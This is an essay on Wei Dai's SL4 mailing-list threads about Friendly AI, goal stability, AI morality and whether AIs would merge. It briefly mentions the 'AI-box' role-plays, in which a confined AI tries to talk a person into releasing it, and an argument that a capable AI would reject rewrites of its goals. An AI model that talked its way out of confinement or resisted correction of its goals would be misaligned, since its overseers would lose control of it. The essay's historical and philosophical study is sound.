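# Wei Dai's posts on the SL4 mailing list before LessWrong

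## What was the SL4 list, and what did Wei Dai post there?

SL4 was an email discussion list about the Singularity, the supposed moment when minds smarter than human ones begin to drive technological change, and about how to make artificial intelligence safe before then. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, founded the list in 2000. Wei Dai, a cryptographer, started fourteen discussions there between May 2002 and September 2008. Eleven months after the last of them, Dai outlined updateless decision theory, in which an agent picks the policy that looked best before any evidence came in, on LessWrong, the group blog that Yudkowsky had opened in February 2009. The SL4 threads make up a large part of the surviving record of Dai's thinking about AI from the years before that post.

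Dai had come to the subject from cryptography. The first dated entries in Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* are August 1994 posts on time stamping to Cypherpunks, a mailing list for people who saw cryptography as a defence of privacy. Over the next few years Dai released Crypto++, a library of cryptographic routines, and described PipeNet, a protocol for anonymous communication. In late 1998 Dai published b-money, a proposal for electronic money that the bitcoin white paper later cited. Dai also filed two patents with Microsoft, and in February 2002, three months before the first SL4 thread, published an attack on SSH2, a protocol for secure remote login. Dai was interested in game theory early on too, and a 1997 Cypherpunks thread contains a game-theoretic analysis of junk mail.

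### Two lists out of one

Both SL4 and the everything-list, which Dai founded in 1998, came out of an older mailing list called Extropians. Dai said in 2011 that he thought this was the case, and the surviving messages support this. The Extropians were techno-optimist, libertarian transhumanists (people who want to use technology to overcome human biological limits) who were active online in the 1990s. *a double feature on the extropians* names Dai, Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson and the cryptographer Hal Finney among the prominent members.

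Dai's earliest recorded threads on Extropians date from September 1997, and one is titled "tunneling through the Singularity". That fits *everything-list and the Singularity*, in which Dai (2010) told members of the everything-list that an interest in the Singularity came before their list.

The everything-list grew out of "algorithmic complexity of God", a thread Dai started on Extropians on 11 January 1998. By 15 January the discussion had turned to possible universes. That afternoon, in *Re: algorithmic complexity of God*, Dai (1998) compared two papers that other members had been sharing, one by the computer scientist Juergen Schmidhuber and one by the physicist Max Tegmark. Dai found their ideas similar and complementary, although neither author had cited the other. Less than four hours later, in *ANNOUNCE: the "everything" mailing list*, Dai (1998) invited the Extropians to a new list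 for discussing the idea that all possible universes exist. Dai offered both papers, and one by Bostrom, as a basis for discussion.

One of the suggested topics was what a reasonable prior would be for the universe one is in. A prior is the set of probabilities an agent assigns before it takes in any evidence. Suppose someone picks up a coin in a joke shop and thinks it is equally likely to be fair or two-headed. If one toss lands heads, the probability that the coin is two-headed rises from 1/2 to 2/3, because a two-headed coin always lands heads and a fair one does so half the time. Someone who started with a different prior would end with a different probability after the same toss. Dai wanted a prior for the case where the unknown is the whole universe.

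SL4 took slightly longer to separate from the Extropians list. Yudkowsky had already tried one offshoot, a list for people who wanted the Singularity to happen. *LIST: Singularitarians* (Yudkowsky, 1999) called the Extropians list "as much as anything, the original parent" of this new list. One complaint he reported about the Extropians list was that its members spent too little time on what to do now. The first SL4 email followed on 6 February 2000, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of the rationality community*.

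The name is short for "shock level 4", the top of a scale that Yudkowsky had devised for future technologies. In *Re: META: How many Transhumanist Moms and Dads?*, Yudkowsky (2000) explained that the scale measured what a person could take in stride, though people often thought it measured how much a person knew about such technologies. Someone at level 2, for example, should be able to think about exploring the galaxy "without turning a hair". The list was therefore for people who could discuss level 4 technologies without first having to get over their shock, and Yudkowsky ran it accordingly. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky (2002) described it as a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" one, with moderation and a preference for advanced topics.

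The split from the Extropians was never a clean one. SL4 held its first live chat, in February 2002, on the Extropy Institute's server. A later page from the old SL4 site explains that the two organisations had no affiliation but shared a machine, and that many of the same people hung about in both chat rooms. (The same page warns newcomers that the helpful person answering their questions may think "the Singularity is a kind of fish".)

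### What the members talked about

In March 2000, during the list's first months, a member posted a *Washington Post* article in which Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, warned that new technologies could bring "something like extinction" within two generations. Greg A (2000), in *Re: [SL4] washington post article*, replied as the chief executive of a small software firm and proposed a programme of "social automation", using a commercial telephone secretary as the working example.

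According to *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, a memoir by an early member, discussion centered on the narrower question of whether an AI with general, human-like ability would be safe or dangerous by default. Yudkowsky argued at length that it would be dangerous, and eventually persuaded the memoir's author.

Yudkowsky's answer to the danger was Friendly AI, his term for an AI designed so that its goals are good for humanity and stay good. In July 2000 he and others incorporated the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) to work on it. Yudkowsky set out the design at length in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. It depends on the difference between ends and means. A supergoal is something the AI wants for its own sake, and every other goal has value only as a means to a supergoal. For example, a Friendly AI would want to upgrade its own hardware only because a more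 capable machine could do people more good, and it would lose its reason to upgrade if it came to expect harm from doing so. The design also has to allow for mistakes in the supergoals themselves. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: AI:This is how we do it*, wanted an AI that could understand what it means when a programmer gives it a supergoal and later exclaims "Oops".

Not everyone on the list accepted this programme. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher with designs of his own, took part in Dai's first thread, and Yudkowsky (2002) answered him the same day in *Re: supergoal stability*. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard wrote a critique of SIAI that started a discussion on SL4, which his page *SIAI critique* calls lively. Hibbard favoured enforceable regulation of AI and accused the institute's side of contempt for the democratic process. Other members reported on things they had tried. Justin Corwin,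 for example, described his "AI-box" experiments, role-plays in which one person plays a confined AI and tries to talk another into letting it out.

According to the memoir, the list began to die down after a couple of years, as members drifted to live chat. But the archive shows people still arguing in the summer of 2008, when Mahoney (2008), in *Re: [sl4] Is there a model for RSI?*, was debating with Stuart Armstrong whether anyone could build a simple model of recursive self-improvement, the process by which an AI improves its own ability to improve itself. Six of Dai's fourteen threads also date from the list's last active period, November 2007 to September 2008.

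### The fourteen threads

These titles and dates come from Timelines Wiki. The grouping by subject is rough, since several threads would fit under more than one heading.

| Subject | Date | Thread |
|---|---|---|
| Goals, morality and Friendly AI | 3 May 2002 | "supergoal stability" |
| | 31 December 2002 | "moral symmetry" |
| | 31 December 2003 | "'friendly' humans?" |
| | 23 October 2004 | "SIAI's direction" |
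| Simulation and experience | 27 March 2004 | "escape from simulation" |
| | 28 June 2004 | "dream qualia" |
| Mathematics and probability | 24 August 2005 | "uncertainty in mathematics" |
| | 11 September 2005 | "mathematical reasoning" |
| | 1 November 2007 | "how to do something with really small probability?" |
| Questions for a superintelligence | 10 November 2007 | "answers I'd like from an SI" |
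| | 13 November 2007 | "answers I'd like, part 2" |
| Cooperation between AIs | 14 July 2008 | "prove your source code" |
| | 16 July 2008 | "trade or merge?" |
| | 7 September 2008 | "Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers" |

Dai started only fourteen threads on SL4 in six years, but by then he wasn't starting many anywhere. Over the same period, the timeline lists twelve from him on the everything-list, which he created. He seems to have divided his subjects between the two lists. Six weeks after starting the "supergoal stability" thread on SL4, he wrote *self-sampling assumption is incorrect* (Dai, 2002), a post about anthropic reasoning, which draws conclusions from the fact that one exists as a particular observer. He sent it to the Extropians list and the everything-list and asked that replies go to the latter. The timeline has no SL4 copy of it.

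The threads on cooperation also use the term expected utility, which is the average value of an act's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. For a patient who cares only about years of life, a treatment that adds ten years with probability 0.3, and otherwise nothing, has an expected utility of three years, so this patient should prefer it to one that adds two years for certain. In 2008 Dai, in *[sl4] trade or merge?*, considered two AIs that build a third to serve both their goals. In a note addressed to "nit-picking decision theorists", Dai explained that the new AI would maximise expected utility using a blend of the two priors and a blend of the two utility functions, the scales on which each AI scores outcomes.

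### What the list of threads leaves out

The timeline counts only threads that Dai started, which its compiler warned would probably miss substantive posts in other people's threads. The omission could be serious. The compiler made an exception for a January 1999 reply on the everything-list, because it seems to be where Dai first proposed what others later called UDASSA, a scheme that weights each moment of experience by the length of the shortest program that picks it out. Counting only opening posts would have left that reply out. Someone would need to go through Dai's SL4 replies in the same way to find out what they contain, but at least one former reader remembered "several interesting exchanges" there between Dai and Yudkowsky.

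The timeline has no SL4 thread by Dai from 2000 or 2001, the list's first two years, and no reply by him from those years has been found. This does not show that he was silent, because messages from 2000 survive in the archive, including Greg A's, and a reply under someone else's subject line is easy to overlook. In the same two years Dai had six threads on Extropians and four on the everything-list, some of them close to SL4's concerns. In *relativism vs equivalidity*, Dai (2001) separated the claim that no objective morality exists from the further claim that all moralities are therefore equally valid and deserve symmetrical treatment. In *no need for anthropic reasoning*, Dai (2001) imagined an oracle without consciousness, built to promote social welfare by answering questions.

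Dai said in 2011 that his personal SL4 archive went back only to 2002. He may have subscribed that year, shortly before his first thread, but he could equally have thrown away his older mail.

### How the archive survived

The remark about the personal archive came up in a discussion of whether to shut down SL4. In March 2011 a subscriber proposed on the list that its owners formally close it, and got a mixed and muted response. The subscriber then compared traffic on several forums, found LessWrong roughly a thousand times more active than SL4, and raised the question there. Some who replied remembered SL4 fondly, and others remembered it as repetitive. One person had chosen to comment on Overcoming Bias, the blog from which LessWrong grew, rather than post to SL4, because they thought readers would not bother to subscribe to a mailing list.

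The reader who remembered Dai's exchanges with Yudkowsky did not mind turning off new posts, but wanted the old ones to stay online so that people could still link to individual messages. Dai offered to import the whole SL4 archive into Google Groups, and the Extropians archive too, if anybody could send him the original mail files, but nobody could. One participant had made a copy of the SL4 website, but Dai did not want to turn its web pages back into emails. He had asked Yudkowsky for the originals a few years earlier and received no answer. The writer Gwern Branwen urged him to at least collect his own scattered posts.

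The subscriber who wanted the list closed calculated that keeping its domain name until 2070 would cost more than $600. He or she doubted that Yudkowsky would pay, and guessed that the site would be gone by 2030 at the latest. The Internet Archive had a backup copy that ran to February 2009, past the last of Dai's threads.

The messages are now on Dai's own web domain. The copies of emails from 2000, 2002 and 2008 all carry software stamps from the early morning of 17 July 2013, within half a minute of one another, so somebody evidently generated the pages in a single run. Somebody also altered them slightly. Yudkowsky's signature on a May 2002 message now links to a web address of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as SIAI was later called, although Dai was still linking to the institute's old address in 2010. Links in the archived messages are therefore poor evidence of what a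 page contained at the time. The Extropians archive also survives, and *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* lets readers browse some 256,000 of its messages from twenty years of discussion.

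## What did Wei Dai ask about Friendly AI?

A Friendly AI has to stay friendly after rewriting itself many times. Choosing its supergoals well at the start would do little good if they could shift later. Dai started his first SL4 thread, "supergoal stability", on 3 May 2002. By that evening, Goertzel and Yudkowsky were disagreeing about whether anyone could know in advance which goals such an AI would keep.

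### Would an AI keep its goals?

Dai had given an opinion on a wider version of this question in January 2002, in a discussion on the Extropians list. He wrote that people and societies change because individuals die and are replaced, because people adopt attractive ideas that turn out not to work, or because they learn something surprising about the nature of reality. Superintelligences (SIs) would presumably not have these problems, so Dai thought it plausible that they would "quickly settle into a stable state", with long-term goals that did not change. After that, rational design would shape them far more than natural selection would.

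Clements (2002), in *Stablity of SIs*, replied that nobody can predict anything about an SI, but still offered some predictions. Clements expected an SI to control its own design, as no human can, and suggested that removing one's own limitations might be so addictive that any mind able to do it would be compelled to. Clements also expected SIs to keep making discoveries about the universe and to use them to gain new abilities. Much of this misses Dai's point, because an SI could keep adding abilities forever without changing what it wants. But the prediction about discoveries somewhat weakens Dai's argument, which assumed that SIs would run out of surprises. If they don't, one of his causes of change would remain. For example, a mind whose goal was to save souls would have to reconsider that goal if it discovered that there were no souls.

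Two weeks after starting the SL4 thread, Dai was treating shared goals as one of several scenarios. On the Extropians list, he suggested discussing what goals superintelligences would have if they all converged on the same ones, what technologies might defeat "the evolutionary pressure towards selfishness", and how a "Sysop", an AI that allocates everyone's resources, should divide them among its users. Eugen Leitl ignored the philosophical questions and advised him to work out how much computing a Sysop would need, since even short-term decisions would require very detailed models of its "serfs".

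Goertzel argued on SL4 that nobody was yet in a position to judge. He wrote that anyone who has worked with complex nonlinear systems knows how hard it is to predict their stability from first principles. He gave the weather as an example. Informal arguments about its stability were popular until the 1970s, when Edward Lorenz's older work on chaos became widely known, and people still cannot predict the weather in detail. Goertzel thought that intuitions about goal systems would probably turn out just as wrong. He expected the real study of the subject to begin once there were AIs of roughly chimpanzee intelligence to experiment on.

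Yudkowsky objected to the comparison. He argued that a Friendly AI makes choices, and that someone who sees its self-improvement as random drift will never look for the forces that make it more than that. He thought its builders would have failed if an observer looked at the finished AI and saw only a complicated dynamic, and not "a mind that understands philosophy and is trying to improve itself".

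Yudkowsky did not think the builders could simply rely on the AI's good judgement, though, because that judgement is part of what they have to build. This put him in a "horrible double bind" whenever he tried to explain the idea. Moral arguments work only on an AI that already listens to them, so they can't help create one. Comparisons with familiar things are also risky because they lead people to expect behaviour that nobody has built into the AI. He thought creating a Friendly AI was more like creating a personal philosophy than like commanding a human or building a tool, but he warned that anyone who meant to succeed would have to do without all three comparisons.

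A commenter on one of Yudkowsky's later posts clearly set out a standard argument for expecting a capable AI to protect its goals. If an AI picks whichever action scores best by some formula, its goal can change only if the formula changes or the AI starts to interpret it differently. Either change will score badly by the formula as the AI currently interprets it. An AI whose goal is to cure malaria, for instance, would reject a rewrite that changed its goal to collecting stamps, because it could foresee that fewer people would be cured.

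This works only for changes whose effects the AI can foresee, so it does not fully answer Goertzel's doubt. An AI could have a good reason for every change and still drift because it misjudged some of them. Yudkowsky later accepted this for badly designed AIs. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Yudkowsky (2008) described the default case as an AI that improves itself haphazardly, with some drift in its values, until it is clever enough to guarantee its own changes and its values freeze permanently. This is close to the stable state Dai had expected in January 2002, except that the frozen values may be wrong.

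Yudkowsky wanted a Friendly AI to have the guarantee from the start and keep it through a billion modifications. Even if each modification carried only a one-in-a-billion risk of corrupting the AI's goals, and the risks were independent, the goals would have only about a 37% chance of surviving them all.

People are still working on the problem. *Metagoals Endowing* (2024) deals with AIs driven partly by top-level goals and partly by "spontaneous self-organization", which allows for both Yudkowsky's picture and Goertzel's. The aim is to guarantee, even if only probabilistically, that properties such as the stability of those goals will last while the AI rebuilds itself.

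### Whose morality should it have?

Dai's next three threads on the subject, between December 2002 and October 2004, were "moral symmetry", "'friendly' humans?" and "SIAI's direction". Timelines Wiki lists them without summaries. But Dai had already written about symmetry between moralities in his November 2001 Extropians post, which distinguished "strict moral relativism" from "moral equivalidity".

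The strict relativist only denies that morality is objective. For Dai this meant that no argument from reason alone can make a person give up a morality that is well defined and consistent. Equivalidity also demands equal treatment of moral systems, so someone who followed it could never mention that one system calls an act good without also mentioning that another calls it evil.

Dai thought equivalidity contradicted itself. It is a moral view, so by its own rule its followers must treat it on equal terms with moralities that include a claim to be superior to all others, and Dai held that this is logically impossible. He also denied that equivalidity follows from strict relativism. Moralities may well be symmetrical in some objective sense, but inferring from that fact what anyone should do commits what philosophers call the naturalistic fallacy.

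Of the many ways to break the symmetry, Dai's favourite was "the indexical fact that I am me". An indexical fact is one that depends on who is speaking, when, or where. A mother can agree that nothing in the universe makes her child matter more than the neighbours' child, and still feed her own first because it is hers. In the same way, Dai simply accepted his own moral system as privileged. Anders Sandberg, another member of Extropians, suspected that people who profess equivalidity similarly have some core morality that they apply regardless.

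This is a good answer for a private person but a more awkward one for someone about to build a very powerful AI, since everyone else can say "I am me" too. Yudkowsky's proposed solution was Coherent Extrapolated Volition (CEV), which he had written up by 2004. The AI would work out what values humanity would settle on after enough reflection, rather than being given its builders' values, and then replace itself with whatever program had the most coherent support among them.

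In the comments on Yudkowsky's 2008 post, Robin Hanson objected that a wish to respect everyone's wishes is still Yudkowsky's own wish, and that many people would see building an AI to take over the world on behalf of that wish as an act of war. Yudkowsky answered that someone who volunteers to split a pie into three equal shares is not on the same moral level as someone who grabs the whole pie, even if both are acting on their own values. Dai's reasoning from 2001 favours Yudkowsky on this point. A builder has to act on some morality, but that doesn't make all builders' choices equally good or bad. But Dai's reasoning doesn't address Hanson's practical worry, because people who feel that someone is imposing a morality on them may fight whether or not they have a philosophical case.

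### Questions for a superintelligence

On 10 November 2007 Dai started "answers I'd like from an SI". The next day a member of the everything-list copied at least six of his questions there and tried to answer them himself:

- How does mathematics really work, and why do people believe that P ≠ NP without a proof? (P ≠ NP is the conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though anyone can quickly check a solution.)
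- How does induction, or learning from experience, really work?
- Is there such a thing as absolute complexity, or is a thing only ever complex relative to a particular Turing machine, an idealised computer?
- How do qualia, the felt qualities of experience, work? Why are some patterns of firing neurons painful and others pleasant?
- How does morality work? If a program simulates a pleasurable pattern of neurons firing, is it twice as good to run it twice, or good at all?
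- "Why am I me", rather than somebody else on this planet or in a different region of the multiverse?

Wei Dai gave an argument with his question about induction. Solomonoff induction is an idealised method of prediction that considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far and gives shorter ones more weight. Suppose someone finds a box that seems to be a halting-problem oracle, a device that can tell whether any program will ever stop running. No computer program can do this, so no hypothesis in Solomonoff's scheme contains such a device. Its prior probability is therefore zero, which no amount of evidence can raise.

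After the box had answered ten thousand hard questions correctly, a person might well start to think it was an oracle, but a Solomonoff reasoner would keep assuming that it contained some ordinary program that had been right so far. Dai thought people knew intuitively not to rule out oracles forever, and he wanted to know how they knew this.

Geddes (2007), in *My answers to Wei Dai's questions*, appealed to Platonic forms, abstract objects that exist outside space and time. On this view, mathematical truths are certain, and probabilities only describe a finite mind's limited knowledge of them. This is a reasonable answer about P ≠ NP, but it doesn't explain how anyone could come to believe in an oracle, or why pain hurts. Geddes answered that running the program twice would generally be better than running it once, but not twice as good. Geddes also said that explaining why Dai was Dai required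 an advanced theory of aesthetic values, which Geddes was not yet willing to reveal.

Dai concluded from his questions that "intelligence != optimization process" ("!=" means "is not equal to" in programming). Yudkowsky tended to describe intelligence as an optimisation process, meaning anything that steers the world towards outcomes that rank high by some standard. This description suits a chess program well, but it is much less clear what standard a person is meeting by wondering "why am I me?". People nevertheless recognise this as a real question, and they sometimes notice that a formal theory such as Solomonoff's has left something out. If this ability is part of intelligence, someone could have a complete theory of optimisation and still not know how to build a machine that has it. Worse, a machine built without it might never notice the lack, since a Solomonoff reasoner, for example,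 would be using its own prior to look for faults in that prior.

"Answers I'd like, part 2" followed on 13 November. Two days later, Adam Safron and Stathis Papaioannou were debating in the thread whether engineers could create a superintelligence by copying a human brain. Papaioannou thought the copy would have to be accurate down to the molecules, and compared the plan to imitating a bird's muscles and nervous system before anyone had built a toy aeroplane powered by a rubber band. Safron thought a model of the neurons would be enough. But he wrote that "emulation isn't understanding", and that people who copied a mind without understanding it could not be sure it would be benevolent. He also thought the copied brain would not know how to improve itself.

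### Two objections to a worked-out design

Tim Freeman proposed an AI that would infer people's goals from their behaviour and then serve a weighted average of those goals. On 21 November, outside the six threads, he answered two objections from Dai to this scheme.

Dai's first objection was about a man who says to the AI, "please get an apple for me". What the man wants depends on what he expects the AI to do, which depends in turn on what the AI believes he expects. Dai asked how the scheme would break this circle. Freeman (2007), in *UCaRtMaAI paper*, replied that the AI would consider many possible explanations of the man's behaviour and give the most weight to the simplest. Each explanation would include a guess about what the man thinks the AI will do, and the preference for simplicity would keep any further circular reasoning short, so the AI would reach a definite answer. Freeman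 could not say what that answer would be, and it might not be what the man had in mind.

The second objection concerned the average. Suppose Ann gives tea 1 point and coffee 2, while Bob gives tea 2 and coffee 1, so the totals are equal. If Bob's scores are multiplied by ten, he will still choose tea, but tea now wins by 21 points to 12. Bob's behaviour doesn't show which set of scores is the true one, so an AI that knows people only by what they do has no obvious way to add their preferences together. Economists call this the problem of interpersonal comparison of utilities.

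Freeman's solution was to put everyone on the same limited scale, such as 0 to 1023. He also argued that people compare preferences all the time. Everyone would agree, he said, that his desire to be alive tomorrow was greater than Dai's desire to eat dinner tomorrow, and he reasoned that if humans can make such judgements, some algorithm can too. Such an algorithm may exist, but Freeman's isn't necessarily it, because 1023 could stand for survival on one person's scale and a good dinner on another's.

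### Dai and Yudkowsky in December 2008

Dai returned to optimisation three months after his last SL4 thread, in the comments on Yudkowsky's 2008 post. Yudkowsky had recently criticised researchers who hoped to build AI from neural networks without understanding how intelligence works. He had said that even if they succeeded, they could not predict a good outcome. Dai thought CEV had the same fault, because it relied on "moral growth" without an understanding of how moral growth works.

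Yudkowsky replied that he had done substantial work on what moral growth consists of, and described it as a set of circuits in the human brain that respond to new facts and arguments. Dai pointed out that the number of possible circuits is enormous. Dai thought a safe design for moral growth was probably as hard to find as one for optimisation, and people knew far less about it. Researchers on optimisation could build on Bayes's work on belief, von Neumann and Morgenstern's on choice, and Pearl's on cause and effect. Dai asked where the equivalent work on moral growth was.

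Yudkowsky thought the two problems were different in kind. An AI can learn to be a better optimiser from its surroundings, because it can see when its methods fail, but human morality exists only in human brains. If evolution ran again from a different start, it would be much more likely to produce good optimisers than human morality, with minds that obsessed over qualia somewhere in between. He concluded that the builders should make the AI intelligent first, and then have it learn morality from people's brains or from traces such as their writing.

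Dai answered that this "simply makes no sense". People could first learn to work out a person's morality from a brain scan or from what the person says and does, and to predict how it would develop. They could then correct any flaws they saw before programming an AI with the result. If they let the AI extract and extend human morality by a process they did not understand, they would have no reason to expect it to go well.

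I think the difference Yudkowsky described is real, but it makes Dai's worry more serious.

If an AI can correct its mistakes about optimisation by seeing what fails, but has no similar test for morality, a mistake in how it extends human values could go unnoticed forever.

Yudkowsky agreed that the questions from 2007 were important, but not that they showed intelligence to be more than optimisation. He wrote that an AI that failed to see a question where humans see one need not be stupid, and that he would sooner look for the difference in its utility function or its prior. The problem remains, though, because somebody still has to choose the prior, and an AI with the wrong one may be unable to find out. Dai concluded that people needed to understand every aspect of intelligence, not just the first one for which they had a good theory, before they tried to build a Friendly AI.

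### Later doubts about safety

Dai later wrote in a LessWrong comment that he feared that a design would be "shown to be safe" when it was not. He had some experience of this kind of failure from his attack on SSH2.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, used the comment in a critique of SIAI. In the passage reproduced in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 1*, he imagined that 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked an argument from the institute that its AI was safe. He still put the chance of an outcome as bad as an unfriendly AI's at more than 90%. Karnofsky admitted that he had no tight argument for this figure and offered Dai's comment to illustrate his thinking. The comment supports his worry much better than his estimate, since we can infer little about how often experts would miss a flaw from the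 fact that they can.

More recently, Dai has come to think that alignment, the problem of making AIs pursue what people actually want, may be impossible to solve in time without a long pause in AI development.

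## Why might AIs merge, and would a merged AI still be rational?

In the summer of 2008, Dai started three SL4 threads within eight weeks on how AIs with different goals might deal with one another. The first was "prove your source code", on 14 July. In that thread he asked how superintelligences could prove to each other what source code they run, a question he repeated in *Newcomb's Problem vs. One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Dai, 2009). An AI can't prove this just by sending its code, since a dishonest AI could send somebody else's.

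### Proving what program one runs

Dai became interested in this through the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose once whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, but if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. A player scores more by defecting whatever the other does, so two players who reason this way end up with 1 point each.

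Yudkowsky had suggested a way to reach mutual cooperation in a game against a "paperclipper", an AI that wants only paperclips. He would cooperate if and only if he expected the paperclipper to cooperate if and only if he did. Dai objected that the paperclipper would want Yudkowsky to expect this and then defect anyway, so Yudkowsky would have to use some resources to check. With the points above, each player gets 2 more points from mutual cooperation than from mutual defection, so a check that used up more than 2 points' worth of resources would not be worth making.

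Game theorists usually assume that players can't convince each other of such things, or can't do so without using too many resources. Dai suspected this was false for some kinds of agents when enough was at stake. Tim Freeman had offered a method in the 2008 thread. If A wants to prove to B that it runs a certain program, A agrees to be replaced by a new machine. Both watch the machine being built and the program being installed. A then shuts down and gives the new machine everything it owns.

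Dai thought this would be so resource-intensive that even superintelligences might cooperate in a one-shot dilemma only when the stakes were high. He asked for less demanding methods, preferably ones that humans could use too. One commenter suggested hardware that lets others verify remotely what software it is running, and gave a system called RPOW as an example. Hal Finney, who wrote RPOW and was also in the discussion, said he was interested in such hardware partly as a prototype for AIs proving things about their code.

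Another commenter thought a player could be trusted if it had nearly always cooperated with those who cooperated. Dai answered that the player might only want a reputation for cooperating. The difference would show up in a game whose result stayed private, which is when the other side most needs to know whether it can trust the player.

### Why merging might beat trading

Two days after asking about source code, Dai suggested that AIs might merge instead of trading with each other. In *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) first considered two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they pay for bargaining and enforcing contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these costs but adds agency costs, the losses that arise when the people running a business pursue their own interests instead of its owners'. A company pays agency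 costs for as long as it has managers and staff to supervise.

Two AIs have the same choice, but Dai thought merging would suit them much better. They could hand over all their information and property to a joint AI whose utility function was a weighted average of theirs. They would only have to check once, while building it, that the new AI had the agreed goal. After that, there would be no separate managers with interests of their own. Dai also thought it much easier to check an AI under construction than to prove what code an existing one was running.

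If the costs of trading continue forever and those of merging don't, the same reasoning applies again to the merged AI and its neighbours. Dai concluded that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton, a single agent that controls all important decisions in its world. The singleton would then maximise a weighted average of the AIs' original utility functions.

Some minds might be unable to merge but still able to modify themselves. Dai thought a group of these minds could do just as well by all adopting the same combined utility function, provided that somebody could verify and enforce the agreement. He suggested a trusted third party for this. He called the process "voluntary borgification", after the Borg, the collective in *Star Trek*. He noticed that it might stop early, because once only two such groups were left, nobody could act as the third party. Freeman's method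 needs no third party, but it only works for minds that can be rebuilt from scratch, which may not include minds that can't merge.

The argument treats an AI as maximising a utility function, although Dai had argued in 2007 that intelligence is more than optimisation. He responded that an intelligence might first deal with goals that aren't optimisation problems, such as answering philosophical questions, and then treat the rest of its work as optimisation.

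The two AIs still have to agree on the weights, and each would want more weight for its own goals. Dai later clarified that he was trying to remove the need for courts, not for bargaining. Within two months, he found that the bargain was harder than choosing weights.

### Paperclips and staples

In *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, posted on 7 September, Dai (2008) wrote that two rational AIs might refuse to merge into a rational AI but agree to merge into an "irrational" one, and gave two examples. He used "rational" as standard decision theory does, to describe an agent that maximises expected utility.

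In the first, one AI wants to turn the universe into paperclips and the other wants to turn it into staples. Each gets 1 unit of utility, or "util", if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes its favourite item, and otherwise gets nothing. They can't both succeed, because that would take 120% of the universe, but they can both fail if they fight a destructive war or convert half the universe each. They therefore have something to gain from an agreement.

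Suppose a paperclip AI and a staple AI build a third AI that values both goals equally. Suppose that, with their combined resources, it would have a 99% chance of reaching the paperclip goal if it pursued that one, and a 98% chance of reaching the staple goal if it pursued that one. (Dai gave no figures for these chances.) Pursuing paperclips has the higher expected utility, 0.99 against 0.98, so the new AI always pursues paperclips. The staple AI can predict this, so it refuses to merge.

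The AIs can't solve this by adjusting the weights. If they give staples slightly more weight, the new AI will switch entirely to staples, and the paperclip AI will refuse instead. At one exact ratio of weights, the new AI would be indifferent between the goals, but it would then have no reason to give each a fair chance and could just pick paperclips.

The two AIs want something like a coin toss between the goals. The new AI would value a toss at 0.985, the average of 0.99 and 0.98, which is less than it expects from going straight for paperclips. No other numbers would make the toss better than both options, because the expected utility of a gamble is an average of the expected utilities of its parts, and an average can't be higher than the highest of them. To satisfy both AIs, the new AI would have to prefer the toss to pursuing either goal for certain. Dai pointed out that standard decision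 theory forbids this.

Wei Dai wrote that the disadvantaged AI should agree only if the merger gave its goal close to a 50% chance. This is too strict as a general rule, because the AI should compare the merger with what it could get otherwise. If each AI had a 40% chance of winning a war, with a 20% chance that both would lose, each should accept anything better than 40%. A much weaker AI might accept far less. The example also works only if the paperclip AI and the staple AI know the odds in advance. If neither knew which goal would turn out to be easier, both might accept an equal weighting, since either could benefit from it.

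### The safe

In the second example, the two AIs want the same kind of thing but have different priors. They find an alien safe with a combination lock. According to a plaque, they may try to open it the next day for $1 per combination. Each AI values the contents at 3 utils and the best other use of $1 at 2 utils. Each is 90% sure that its guess at the combination is right, but their guesses differ. They have until the next day to decide whether to merge.

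If the two AIs stay separate, each expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 utils from trying its own guess, which is more than the 2 utils it would get by spending the dollar on something else, so both try. If they merge and the new AI averages their priors, it gives each guess a probability of 0.45, since each guess has 90% support from one AI and practically none from the other. A try is then worth 0.45 × 3 = 1.35 utils, which is less than 2, so the new AI doesn't try to open the safe. The original AIs foresee this and refuse to merge.

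The new AI could also try the second combination if the first one failed, an option Dai did not discuss. After a failure, it would think the second guess about 82% likely to be right, so that guess would be worth spending a dollar on. But the whole plan still loses utility on average. Its 90% chance of opening the safe is worth 2.7 utils, while the money it spends is worth 3.1 utils on average, because the new AI always spends the first dollar and spends the second 55% of the time.

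The example works only if each AI cares about its own dollar and not the other's. An AI that cared about both would think its partner was about to waste $1 on a wrong number. It would then be willing to merge, because it would value leaving both dollars unspent at 4 utils and the two attempts together at no more than 3.

Dai thought the two examples showed that rationality needed a broader definition. Decision theorists had developed the standard theory for individuals, but an AI might have to represent the beliefs and interests of a group, either because it came from a merger or because somebody had designed it to serve a whole society.

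### Would a coin toss solve the problem?

One reader of the paperclip example first thought that the AIs could toss the coin themselves. They would give up their power, toss a coin that both trusted, and then build an AI to maximise the winner's utility function. With the figures above, the paperclip AI expects half of 99%, or 49.5%, and the staple AI expects 49%. Both figures are higher than the 40% chance each would have in a war. The new AI is an ordinary maximiser of expected utility, because the toss happens before it is built. If one of the original AIs is stronger, they can use a biased coin.

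The AIs would need to give up control of their resources before the toss, because an AI that lost while still controlling its own would have a 40% chance of getting its way by fighting and no chance by keeping its word.

In another version of the reply, the AIs bargain over a probability distribution for the weights, draw one set of weights from it, and build the new AI with those. This also covers cases such as two AIs dividing a dollar that each values in proportion to its share. Every division scores the same if the weights are equal, and one side gets the whole dollar if they differ even slightly. No choice of weights would make the new AI divide the dollar fairly, but a random draw can give each side a fair chance of getting it.

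I think this answers the first example, because two rational AIs can merge into a rational one as long as they can make a binding agreement to toss first. But it does not show that the pair was rational in the standard sense before the merger. Taken as a single agent, the pair preferred a toss to either goal for certain, which the standard theory forbids.

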